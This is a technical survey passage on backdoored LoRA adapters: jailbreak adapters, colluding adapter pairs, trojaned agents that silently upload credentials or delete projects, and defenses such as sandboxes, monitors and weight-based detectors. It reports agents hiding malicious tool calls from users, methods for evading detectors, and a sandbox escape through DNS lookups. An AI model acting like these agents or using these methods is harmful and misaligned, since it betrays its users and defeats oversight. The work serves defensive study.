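For a fixed loss, the total is smallest when σₙ² equals Lₙ, which gives the task a weight of 1/(2Lₙ). Suppose the loss is 2 on recipes and 0.5 on the hidden behaviour. The weights are then 0.25 and 1, and each task contributes 0.5 to the first part of the formula. Without weighting, recipes would contribute four times as much as the hidden behaviour. In practice σₙ changes during training, so the balance is approximate.

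The second problem arises when two tasks' gradients point partly in opposite directions, which makes their dot product negative. Wei and colleagues then remove the part of one gradient that works against the other. If one gradient is (−1, 2) and the other is (1, 0), the first becomes (0, 2). The two are now at right angles, which Liang and colleagues described as the ideal arrangement for an attacker. The training procedure creates this arrangement whenever two tasks conflict. The two remedies may interfere with each other when used together.

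The adapter also learns to open its answer with words of agreement only when the trigger appears. This exploits the weakness described above, since a model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on. Wei and colleagues report that they checked the answers and found them harmful, which an agreeable opening alone doesn't prove.

Wei and colleagues report a 16.0% improvement in attack success rate over the best earlier attacks on LoRA adapters, and an average improvement of 16.5% on the useful tasks. They say those earlier attacks either train an adapter directly on poisoned data or alter an existing one by merging or further training. They ran their experiments on Llama 3 8B Instruct, Llama 2 7B Chat and ChatGLM 6B. They tested the attack on harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and measured the models' skills with BBH and MMLU, which test reasoning and knowledge.

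The two percentages are hard to compare with other results. An improvement of 16% could mean a rise from 50% to 66% or from 50% to 58%. The 2025 workshop version of *JailbreakLoRA* gave different figures, 10% for attack success and 20% for the useful tasks, so the size of the advantage evidently depends on the details of the experiment. Both versions found that the attack and the skills can improve together. In the full version, a system for recommending adapters also selected the malicious ones more often than those made with other attacks, which suggests that better skills would help them spread.

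### Adapters that are safe apart and unsafe together

The triggers described so far all appear in the prompt. In *Colluding LoRA* (2026), Ding describes pairs of adapters whose only trigger is being loaded together. Each adapter alone leaves the model's refusals almost unchanged. With both loaded, the model complies with harmful requests from any user, in ordinary wording.

Ding tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. One adapter made the model write in the style of Shakespeare, and the other helped with maths. When loaded separately, the adapters often produced no harmful answers on AdvBench. When loaded together on Qwen, they produced harmful answers to 100% of the requests according to one automatic judge and 91% according to another. On Llama, the figure reached 98%. Success rates were lower on HarmBench, a harder set of requests, probably because Ding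 had used other AdvBench requests in training.

The adapters also looked useful. On Llama, the style adapter cut perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, from 15.9 to 5.6 on Shakespearean text, and the maths adapter cut it from 3.5 to 2.0 on maths problems. General knowledge scores barely changed, and the models wrongly refused at most 3% of harmless requests, whether they had one adapter or both.

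Two adapters that are each safe alone can make a model unsafe together because refusing works a little like a threshold. Suppose a model's score for refusing is 10 points above its score for complying, and each adapter cuts that lead by 7. With one adapter the lead is 3, which the softmax function converts to a 95% chance of refusing. With both, the lead is −4 and the chance is about 2%. Real behaviour is less tidy, but Ding's measurements show a similar pattern. Each adapter alone made harmful answers somewhat more likely without weakening refusals much, and refusals failed only when both were present.

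When Ding combined either adapter with an ordinary coding adapter, the model stayed about as safe as before, so merging alone did not cause the effect. Small changes to how strongly each adapter counted in the mix seemed unlikely to prevent it, so a user can't rely on turning both down slightly.

*LoRango* (2026) reports the same kind of effect in image generators. On two versions of Stable Diffusion, matched pairs of adapters produced the attacker's hidden behaviour about 98% of the time, compared with 3% to 5% when each adapter was used alone.

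#### What this means for testing combinations

A hub can't test every combination, because 10,000 adapters form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three. Ding found that sets of three and four also worked on Llama. A hub that checks each upload separately would pass every member of such a set.

The task is much easier for someone deploying a model, who only has to test the combinations they will run. Three adapters that users can switch on and off freely make three pairs and one set of three. If the deployment always loads all three, there is only one combination to test. The tester doesn't need to know a trigger, because the refusals disappear for everyone. A plain set of harmful requests would have exposed Ding's pairs. But the tester has to repeat the test after adding an adapter, even if the new adapter passed on its own. An adapter already merged into a downloaded model also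 counts as part of the combination.

The attacker also has to get both adapters onto the same model. Ding suggests presenting them as a matching set or recommending in the model card that people use them together. Such recommendations are common and usually innocent, but a tester can use them to choose which combination to try first.

In Ding's printed examples, the base model explains each refusal in terms of the request, while both adapters, when loaded alone, answer all four harmful requests with the same short sentence. Such uniform refusals could be another clue that prompts a tester to look more closely, but an honest producer who trained an adapter on a stock refusal would get the same result.

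### Whether open weights make the switch pointless

Anyone who runs an open model can remove its refusals without a trojan. *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70b* describes doing this on a budget of less than $200. A companion post with almost the same title reports that the resulting model refused fewer than 1% of harmful prompts on two tests and kept its general performance. Hiding a switch in an adapter to remove refusals may therefore seem pointless.

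This objection is right about someone who runs the model and wants harmful answers. They gain nothing from a secret trigger, and keeping trojaned adapters off the hubs wouldn't stop them. The objection also mostly holds for a hobbyist who is the only user of a model on their own computer. No stranger can send prompts to the model, and if the hobbyist happens to type the trigger, they might get an unpleasant answer to a request they chose to make.

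It fails when one person deploys the model and other people use it. For example, a company might run a homework helper for children and load a maths adapter to improve it. The company tests several hundred harmful requests, the model refuses nearly all of them, and the company opens the service. The attacker can then post the trigger on a forum, and any child who copies it gets a chatbot that no longer refuses. The company never chose to remove the refusals, and its tests suggested that the model would refuse, but it pays for the answers and they appear under its name.

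The attacker learns little this way, since they could have asked a model of their own, but they gain the use of somebody else's service and access to its users. The harm falls on those users, on anyone they hurt with the answers, and on the company. With a pair of adapters like Ding's, nobody needs to know a trigger, because every user gets the weakened model as soon as the company loads the second adapter.

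Deployers can easily end up in this position because they often give an adapter only a quick check before loading it, according to Lelle. A company that screens answers with a separate filter is less exposed because the adapter doesn't change the filter's weights, but the filter has to catch what the model would otherwise have refused to write. The danger is greatest when strangers can write the prompts and the model's refusals are the only protection.

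## Adapters that make tool-using agents act for an attacker

When a model can run commands, edit files or send email, a backdoor can cause harm even if no one reads or believes the model's output. Dong and colleagues first showed this with adapters for LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model. In tests from 2026, small current models with trojaned adapters carried out hidden actions more reliably and didn't mention them to the user. Limiting what an agent may do can stop many of these actions, but it does little to prevent false advice.

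### How text becomes an action

A language model only produces text. To make an agent, a developer connects the model to a program called an agent framework, which gives it tools such as a file reader, a command line or an email account. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a folder of cooking notes. The framework sends the model this request and a description of each tool. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool (such as the file reader) and gives its inputs (such as a file's name). The framework runs the call, adds the file's contents to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

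*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's framework often runs commands with the user's permissions. If a backdoor makes the model add a second tool call, the framework runs that too, because it checks that the call has the right form but not whether the user wanted it.

In older frameworks, the model wrote its action as text in a set layout, and the framework extracted the command. Current frameworks usually give each tool a schema listing the inputs it accepts, and the model returns a structured call that fits the schema. Many also use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to find and call outside tools. *Trojan's Whisper* (2026) warns that this lets agents use third-party packages, so users trust more outside code. Standard formats also help attackers, because a malicious call that works in one agent is more likely to work in another.

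### The first tests, on LLaMA 33B

Dong and colleagues built two trojaned agents with LangChain, a widely used agent framework. They chose the 33-billion-parameter version of LLaMA because smaller versions could fail to use the tools correctly.

In the first test, a common request to install a program made the agent download and run a script chosen by the attacker. The researchers used a harmless script in place of malware. They tested 100 versions of the request, which GPT-3.5 wrote to reflect the different ways users would phrase it, and 100 unrelated requests. They compared ordinary poisoning with FUSION, which adds an over-poisoned adapter to a benign one.

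| Attack | Poisoned examples per 100 clean ones | Answers with the attacker's download command | Answers the agent could execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 10 | 77% | 52% |
| Ordinary poisoning | 30 | 70% | 64% |
| Ordinary poisoning | 50 | 34% | 30% |
| FUSION | 30 | 50% | 28% |
| FUSION | 50 | 55% | 23% |
| FUSION | 100 | 99% | 86% |

FUSION's 86% was by far the best of its three results, and with less poisoned data it did worse than ordinary poisoning. The last two columns differ because a command must be in exactly the right format, so a tool call may fail if one word is out of place, while a chatbot's advertisement would still work.

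The attacker's command never appeared in response to an unrelated request. Requests to install some other program would have been a harder test, because they are more likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

In the second test, the trigger was meant to make the agent send a phishing email from the user's account to a particular person. With 10 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, ordinary poisoning put the attacker's link in 45% of outputs, and with 30 it did so in 63%. It failed with 50, and FUSION failed too. Dong and colleagues suggest that the framework's long instructions for the email tool may have made training unstable and weakened the connection between the trigger and the planted text, but they did not test this. The two percentages count outputs that contained the link, not emails the agent could send. In the first test, the equivalent gap was 4 to 32 percentage points, so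 the share of working emails was probably lower.

### Backdoored agents in 2026

Li and colleagues found that attacks on older models sometimes fail on newer ones, so the LLaMA results may not apply to newer models. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, as software agents. Once the date in the agent's instructions reached a chosen year, the agent made the tool call the user needed and added another that uploaded the user's credentials. The hidden call appeared in at least 99.6% of 1,000 triggered requests and at most 0.6% of 1,000 untriggered ones.

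None of the agents' replies to the triggered requests mentioned the upload. The original Qwen models, when shown the same call and its result, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The researchers made each poisoned example by adding one call to a normal conversation and leaving the reply unchanged, so the models learned to reply as if the call had never happened, even though the training did not explicitly reward silence. A user who reads only the agent's summary of its work will miss the upload.

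#### Unfamiliar projects

Pallakonda and colleagues took their test requests from the same generated collection as their training examples, which may make the backdoor look more dependable than it would be in use. Syros and colleagues tested this directly on two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights. They put the trigger in files the agent came across while working, so the user's request was ordinary. Depending on the adapter, the agent then deleted the project's files, leaked the commands the user typed or opened the computer to a remote connection.

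| Poisoned examples per 100 clean ones | Success on tasks like those in training | Success on unfamiliar code projects |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 86–100% | 33–63% |
| 50 | 86–100% | 84–95% |

The agents almost never took these actions without the trigger. The false trigger rate was zero in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, action and amount of poison, and 5% in the other.

Syros and colleagues describe an attacker who shares a complete model. But they planted the backdoor with LoRA, and the table's figures come from that stage, so an attacker could probably share the same backdoor as an adapter. Dong and colleagues' main finding therefore holds on current small models, with higher success rates.

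The newer attack took more preparation because these models write out their reasoning before they act, and the poisoned examples had to include reasoning that acknowledged the trigger. Without it, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 95% to 1% on the smaller model and from 84% to 0% on the larger. Someone who reads the agent's reasoning might therefore notice the backdoor, but this check is not dependable. In other work cited by Syros and colleagues, a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless.

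#### How much poisoned data an agent backdoor needs

Lelle's experiments on the injection filter didn't show whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. Pallakonda and colleagues varied both in 161 training runs and found that the number mattered. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, and runs with 750 could fail even when those examples made up nearly half the data. Success became common at about 1,000 examples, far more than the 23 needed to backdoor Lelle's filter.

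Clean examples did not prevent the backdoor, but they made it less likely to activate without its trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 working backdoors activated on at most 2% of untriggered requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority. An attacker controls the mix of examples, so for a defender this mainly suggests that careless attacks may be noticeable in ordinary use.

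#### The effect on ordinary work

Planting the backdoor made Syros and colleagues' agents worse at ordinary programming. The researchers then briefly trained the agents on clean tasks, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions. TerminalBench-Lite evaluates how well agents work on a command line, and SWE-bench Verified evaluates how well they fix real software problems.

| Model and benchmark | Original | After planting the backdoor | After further training |
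|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
| 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 9B, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 9B, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

Syros and colleagues say further training recovers most or all of the lost performance. The smaller model did recover well, and its backdoor still worked 96% of the time. The larger model recovered that much only if tasks that timed out are excluded, and users would notice those timeouts. The smaller model's gain over the original on TerminalBench-Lite is also not a fair comparison, because the original didn't get the extra training.

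Fine-tuning on clean data can cause a similar drop. Syros and colleagues cite research in which it cost small coding models about five points.

#### Backdoors that depend on the agent framework

Syros and colleagues created their poisoned examples with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then tested the same backdoors in two other agents. Success rates for the two models were 97% and 91% in Claude Code, 74% and 77% in the open-source agent Pi, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex. Codex uses a different command format, which probably explains most of the drop. The researchers also trained a backdoor that worked in Claude Code but never in Pi, so a clean test in one framework is weak evidence about another.

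Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), in *Model-as-a-Trojan*, trained an adapter for Qwen3 8B that needed no trigger phrase. It leaked a secret at the start of a conversation whenever the model had access to a command line, but not in a plain chat, so no amount of testing in a chat window would have exposed it. An adapter like this has to be tested with the tools the model will have in use.

Other agent backdoors use triggers based on meaning. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes fine-tuned agents that retrieve stored information about a user and leak it through calls that look like ordinary searches. The attacker can then use the replies to those searches to steer the conversation and draw out more information. Haryati and Zychlinski mention a small public demonstration of a LoRA adapter that sends an email when a certain topic comes up, much like the agent in Dong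 and colleagues' second test.

### Limiting what the agent can do

A user can contain an agent without knowing whether its adapter is trojaned if the agent's framework treats every tool call as potentially malicious and limits what the call can do.

These limits have to be outside the model. Haryati and Zychlinski added instructions telling the model not to run hidden commands of this kind, and it still ran them in all 20 trials. The instructions only added text to the model's input and didn't remove the behavior its adapter had learned.

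#### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs for its job. The agent that tidies cooking notes needs to read one folder and write to another. It doesn't need an email account, a command line or the user's passwords, and if it has no access to them, a backdoor can't use them.

Credentials need particular care because agents often run in environments that contain access keys for other services. When Haryati and Zychlinski removed the secret their adapter targeted, the model still ran its command but had nothing to send. A user can also leave a fake key where an agent might find it and watch for attempts to use it.

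#### Sandboxes

A sandbox runs commands in isolation from the rest of the computer. Many sandboxes also restrict the network, but one remaining opening can be enough to leak data. Haryati and Zychlinski's adapter got a secret out of a sandbox that blocked all network traffic except domain-name lookups. It failed when the sandbox had no network at all or allowed lookups only for approved names. In the second case, the refused lookups also warned the defenders.

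An agent can find this gap even without a trojan. Haryati and Zychlinski report that an OpenAI research agent with no malicious training found the same way out in 2026, and OpenAI paused work with its most capable models while it fixed the problem.

A sandbox protects what is outside it. If it contains the only copy of a project, the file-deleting backdoor that Syros and colleagues tested would still destroy the project. It is safer to give the agent a copy and check its changes before they replace the original.

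#### Human approval

Many frameworks can ask the user for approval before running a tool call, but this works only while the user reads the requests. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to check carefully at first, then switch to automatic approval as the agent keeps getting things right. In their tests, 95% to 97% of the hidden calls came alongside the call the user had requested, so a hurried user could easily approve both.

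A more realistic policy is to ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting files, sending data outside the organisation or installing software. The request should show the exact tool call rather than the model's description of it, since the description may leave out the harmful part.

### Checking commands before they run

Software can check far more tool calls than a person can. Pallakonda and colleagues built a two-stage monitor. A small classifier first rates how dangerous each call looks, without reading the conversation. If it rates a call as critical, a larger language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call.

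In a test on 10,007 command-line calls, the monitor's classifier alone caught every hidden upload but flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. Adding a second model with 2 billion weights cut this to 1.73% without missing any uploads, with an average delay of about half a second per call. A smaller second model missed two uploads that the classifier had caught, so the extra stage can also make detection worse.

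The classifier had not seen the upload command in training, which makes the result more convincing. But every malicious call in the test contained that same command. The classifier recognised it in thousands of different conversations, but how well it would recognise other harmful commands is still unknown. An agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would also set off about 17 false alarms a day.

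#### A filter for disguised commands

A simpler filter blocks commands that contain known malicious text, such as the address of an attacker's website, but an attacker can get around it by writing the same command differently. Fu and Gao (2026) tested a filter that checks a command's structure instead, in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, a study mainly about removing backdoors by projection. The filter undoes some common disguises, then checks for suspicious combinations of steps, such as downloading a script and running it immediately.

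Fu and Gao started with 144 malicious answers from a backdoored Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights. They tested six ways of writing the malicious command in each answer, for a total of 864 outputs. Checking against a list of known malicious text caught every output in four of the forms and none in the other two. The structural filter caught all 864, with no false alarms on clean answers.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than 864 independent trials would provide. Each form was either always caught or always missed, so the test is closer to six trials than to 864. All six forms also downloaded and ran a script. Fu and Gao chose both the disguises and the filter's rules, and an attacker who knew the rules could look for a harmful command that they don't cover. For example, deleting a project or attaching a confidential file to an email doesn't require downloading a script.

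Filters also need harder tests for false alarms. Legitimate installation guides often tell people to download and run a script, so a filter that blocks this pattern could interfere with a software agent. An agent with a narrow job can avoid part of the problem by running only commands on a short approved list.

### Why containment does little about false advice

Containment works on actions because they have to pass through the framework, which can block harmful ones. It doesn't stop false advice, which only has to reach the user. Dong and colleagues' medical adapter recommended an invented drug without opening a file, using the network or running a command. The harm was in the answer itself, which is what the user had loaded the adapter to get.

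Fu and Gao acknowledge that their filter can find a dangerous structure in code but can't detect a persuasive sales message, which has the same structure as honest text. Lelle's trojaned injection filter is even harder to contain because it causes harm by labelling a malicious message "benign", which is one of its normal outputs.

Some tools fall between these two cases. A company can restrict an email agent to approved recipients, which would stop it from writing to strangers. But the agent could still send a colleague false information, and the message would pass the framework's checks on tool, recipient and format.

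The only protection at this point is to check the output against something that doesn't depend on the adapter. A hospital could compare every drug name in an answer with its own list of medicines. That would catch an invented drug, but not a real one recommended for the wrong patient. Similarly, an agent that can only read cooking notes and save recipes can't leak a password, but it can still add Bramblewick jam to every picnic recipe it saves.

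## Screening an adapter's weights without running it

Several research groups have tried to detect trojaned adapters from the weights in A and B alone. Their best detectors classified all or nearly all test adapters correctly. But the researchers had trained all of these adapters themselves, and accuracy sometimes fell to chance when the attack or the base model changed. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that an adapter is safe, and on a large hub most alarms could be false.

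### Singular values and spectral signatures

A rank-8 adapter can move a layer's output along only eight directions, but A and B don't directly show how strong each one is. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A changes both matrices without changing the adapter's behaviour. Most detectors therefore examine the product BA, which always splits into r simple parts:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

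Each part responds to one input direction v and moves the output along one direction u. These directions all have length one, so the strength of each part is its singular value σ. If σ₁ is 6 and σ₂ is 1, an input along v₁ moves the output six times as far as an equally large input along v₂.

In the recipe adapter, the jam backdoor might need only one strong part, which responds to "picnic" and moves the output towards "Bramblewick". Tidying up cooking notes might take many weaker parts. The trojaned adapter would then have an unusually large first singular value. A pattern in the singular values that suggests a backdoor is called a spectral signature, because mathematicians call the full set of singular values a spectrum. A harmless adapter could show the same pattern if its task were very simple, such as answering every question in one word.

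### A check that picked up training settings

Dong and colleagues tried a basic version of this idea on their own trojaned adapters. For shallow, middle and deep layers, they plotted the largest singular value of the change to a query matrix against that of the change to a value matrix. The trojaned adapters clustered together, while benign adapters, mostly from Hugging Face, were scattered across the plot.

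The plot mostly reflected how people had trained the adapters and was little help in identifying poisoned ones. Clean adapters trained with the same settings as the trojaned ones also sat close together. The adapters from Hugging Face were scattered because their producers had used different training methods, settings and data.

A convincing test therefore needs two kinds of clean adapter. Some should be trained with the same recipe as the trojaned ones, so that only the poison differs. Many others should come from unrelated developers who used their own recipes, to show how often the detector would raise a false alarm on a real hub. The tests of the next three detectors included no adapters from unrelated developers.

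### Twenty numbers for each adapter

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) combines five statistics for the change to each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), which gives 20 numbers per adapter.

| Statistic | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | Strength of the strongest part |
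| Frobenius norm | √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) | Overall size of the change |
| Concentration | σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ) | Share of the total in the strongest part |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, with pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ) | How evenly the parts share the total |
| Kurtosis | Calculated from the entries of BA | How far a few entries stand out from the rest |

Suppose one rank-4 adapter has singular values of 4, 4, 4 and 4, and another has 13, 1, 1 and 1. Both sets add up to 16, so the concentration, which is the largest value's share of the total, is 0.25 for the first adapter and 0.81 for the second. The entropy is 1.39 for the first and 0.69 for the second. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected trojaned adapters to look more like the second.

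They combined the 20 numbers using logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. An adapter that scores above a threshold counts as poisoned. They trained a separate detector for each of three base models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. For each one, they used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to set the weights and threshold, then tested the detector on 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters. Each detector classified all 100 of its test adapters correctly.

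No single statistic could have done this. The next table gives each statistic's AUC when used alone, averaged over the four matrices. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Base model | Largest singular value | Frobenius norm | Concentration | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
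| Qwen | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Gemma | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The largest singular value, which Dong and colleagues relied on, was a poor indicator of whether an adapter was poisoned for all three models. The most useful statistic also varied by model, so a new base model needs its own detector, trained on clean and poisoned adapters for that model.

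#### How much the perfect score shows

Fifty clean adapters are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags 5.8% of clean adapters would still have a one in 20 chance of flagging none in a sample of 50.

The poisoned adapters used to test the detector were also similar to those used to train it. Both groups had the same two triggers, a rare word and a short phrase, and between 1% and 5% of their training data was poisoned. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list the datasets behind their clean adapters but not those behind the poisoned ones. If the datasets differed, the detector could have partly learned to recognise a dataset instead of a backdoor. They also don't report how often the backdoors worked.

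Their adapters were also unusual. Each one changed only the attention matrices in layer 21, which were the matrices the detector examined, so any backdoor had to be there. Most public adapters change many layers, and many also change the feed-forward matrices, so a backdoor could be spread more thinly or sit somewhere else. The choice of layer also mattered. On a combined measure of separability from 0 to 1, adapters that changed layer 21 scored 0.79 and those that changed layer 9 scored 0.07.

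Another experiment gives some reason to think that the detector was measuring the backdoor itself. The backdoor made the model write a particular word. In the Llama adapters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest output direction of one attention matrix and listed the 20 words it favoured most. With 5% poisoned data, the planted word or a variant of it had an average rank of about 5, while in clean adapters it never appeared on the list. With 1% poisoned data, it was nearly always missing. Someone examining a suspicious adapter could try the same test, although there would be no single word to find if the backdoor produced varied advice.

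### Comparing the sizes of the changes

Lelle's detector uses the size of each change and ignores how it divides into parts. For each of the 196 matrices that the injection filter changes, Lelle calculated the Frobenius norm of BA and divided it by the square root of the number of entries to make large and small matrices comparable. The detector's score is the standard deviation of these 196 numbers. Computing the score takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

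Lelle tested it on 4 clean and 30 trojaned adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and every trojaned adapter scored higher than every clean one. If the score were unrelated to poisoning, the chance of the four clean adapters scoring lowest would be one in 46,376. This was the best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried, but 19 attempts are far too few to explain the result. All the adapters came from the same recipe, which rules out the problem that Dong and colleagues ran into.

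The false alarm rate is another matter, since four clean adapters say almost nothing about it. The gap was also narrow, with the lowest trojaned score only 1% above the highest clean one. Lelle later trained adapters at two other ranks, three clean and three trojaned at each, and the scores differed far more between ranks than between clean and trojaned adapters:

| Rank | Clean scores (× 10⁻⁵) | Trojaned scores (× 10⁻⁵) |
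|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 |

A threshold set at rank 16 would miss every trojaned adapter at rank 8 and flag every clean one at rank 32. The user can read the rank from the configuration file and set a threshold for that rank, but this requires clean adapters to compare against.

#### Other base models

The method failed on Qwen 2.5 7B. With 4 clean and 19 trojaned adapters, the AUC fell from 1 to 0.645, and the best of the 19 statistics reached 0.697. The random starting values of A now affected the score more than the poison did. Poisoning raised the score by about a quarter of the normal variation between clean adapters, compared with about four times that variation on the smaller model. More clean adapters wouldn't help, because the clean and trojaned scores overlap.

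On Llama 3.2 1B, the original score was again close to guessing, but the average norm perfectly separated three clean adapters from three trojaned ones. This is much weaker evidence than the first Qwen result, because any one statistic has a one in 20 chance of ranking three trojaned adapters above three clean ones by luck, and Lelle had many statistics to choose from. Lelle's other detector, which runs the adapter on test prompts, worked on all three models without adjustment.

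Lelle also disagrees with Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues about which statistics reveal a backdoor. In Lelle's first test, statistics based on norms worked best and measures of concentration were close to guessing, the reverse of what Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found. The choice of clean adapters may explain part of this. Lelle's were all trained on one task with the same data, so their norms were nearly identical and a small increase stood out. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained theirs on eight different datasets, which probably made the norms vary much more.

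Lelle's approach therefore suits users who can train several clean adapters for the same task, base model and rank, but those users have little need for an adapter from a stranger.

### Training a classifier on all the weights

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) uses a neural network to find the differences. It calculates BA for the query and value matrices in every layer and stacks the results into one block. For Llama 2 7B, the block holds 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, about 1.07 billion numbers. A convolutional layer, which scans for local patterns, shrinks the block, and further layers classify the adapter as clean or backdoored.

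Sun and colleagues trained 13,300 adapters and released them as a benchmark called PADBench. It is by far the largest collection in these studies, but it is split across many separate experiments. A typical experiment had 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters that shared a base model, a task and a rank. The researchers used 400 to train and check the classifier and kept 100 for testing. Accuracy was between 98% and 100% in nearly every experiment, including ones on seven different base models. In one experiment, 100 training adapters were enough to reach 97% accuracy.

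#### Attacks missing from the training data

In those experiments, the classifier had trained on adapters with the same kind of trigger. Sun and colleagues also tested it on unfamiliar triggers in adapters that sort news stories by topic. The triggers were a fixed sentence, a rare word, a certain sentence structure and a biblical writing style.

| Tested on | Trained on fixed sentence | Trained on rare word | Trained on structure | Trained on style | Trained on the other three |
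|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98% | 50% | 61% | 50% | 93% |
| Rare word | 54% | 100% | 57% | 50% | 90% |
| Sentence structure | 54% | 50% | 99% | 50% | 91% |
| Writing style | 64% | 50% | 95% | 100% | 95% |

Half the test adapters were clean, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. A classifier trained on one attack did little better than that against most of the others. The AUC was often much higher than the accuracy, reaching 0.965 in one case where accuracy was 64%. The classifier still ranked most backdoored adapters above the clean ones, but its threshold was in the wrong place. A defender can't easily correct the threshold without examples of the new attack.

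Training on three attacks, modifying the training method and averaging three classifiers together raised accuracy on the fourth attack to between 90% and 95%. With only two attacks in the training data, accuracy on the sentence-structure trigger was at most 59%. A hub would therefore need to train its classifier on a wide range of known attacks, and a new kind of trigger could still get past it.

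#### A result that came out backwards

Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank of each matrix during training. Accuracy was 50% and the AUC was zero, meaning the classifier rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one.

A classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters scored 100%, even though the adapters' backdoors worked only 11% of the time on average. It was evidently detecting a difference in the training data, whether or not that data had produced a working backdoor. Sun and colleagues count this as a strength because they want to catch weak backdoors too. But a high detection score therefore doesn't prove that an adapter is dangerous, and harmless differences in training might cause false positives.

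A classifier works only for blocks of the size it was trained on, so a base model with different dimensions needs a new classifier. An attacker who trains a copy of the detector can also alter an adapter to evade it. In one test, this worked 65% of the time, but the backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 79%.

### Backdoors in the feed-forward matrices

Both PEFTGuard and the 20-number detector examine only attention matrices, although several experiments found that backdoors depend mainly on the feed-forward layers. Such detectors may still work, depending on how the attacker made the adapter.

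If the attacker trains all the matrices together on poisoned data, the attention matrices change too. In Lelle's adapters for the smaller Qwen model, poisoning increased the average norm of the feed-forward matrices by 2% to 3% and that of the attention matrices by 0.4% to 1.4%. The average attention norm had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.99 for the feed-forward norm. An attention-only detector would therefore have had a weaker but still useful signal.

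Merging can completely remove the signal from the weights that a detector checks. The feed-forward merge in Liu and colleagues' *LoRATK* leaves the original weights of a query-and-value adapter unchanged, so a detector that checks only attention weights will give the merged file the same score as the clean one. Training the detector on more examples can't fix this, and it has to include every matrix that the adapter changes.

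A merge like this is visible in the list of target modules, which would include the query, value and feed-forward matrices but not key or output. Liu and colleagues suggest flagging adapters with rare combinations of modules. Four common combinations cover nearly all the adapters they counted for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the check would flag fewer than 1% of them for closer inspection. It also takes very little compute, since the matrix names are in the header of the weights file. An attacker can evade it by giving the merged adapter a common combination.

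### False alarms on a large hub

Screening weights is fast enough to cover a whole hub. At one second per adapter, a single processor could check 100,000 adapters in about 28 hours. But at that scale, even a small false alarm rate produces many false alarms.

Suppose 100 of the 100,000 adapters are trojaned, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of the 99,900 clean ones, which is 999 adapters. Only 9% of the 1,099 flagged adapters are trojaned. The next table repeats the calculation for lower false alarm rates. The last column shows how many clean adapters a researcher would have to test, with no false alarms, to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than the one in that row.

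| False alarm rate | Clean adapters flagged | Share of flagged adapters that are trojaned | Clean adapters needed to confirm the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 9% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 91% | About 30,000 |

The perfect scores described above came from tests with at most about 50 clean adapters each. Classifying all 50 correctly is still consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 5.8%. At that rate, the detector would flag about 5,800 clean adapters along with the 100 trojaned ones. Sun and colleagues' classifier would do worse against an unfamiliar attack. If it were 90% accurate on both clean and trojaned adapters, it would catch 90 trojaned adapters and flag 9,990 clean ones, so one in 112 flagged adapters would be trojaned.

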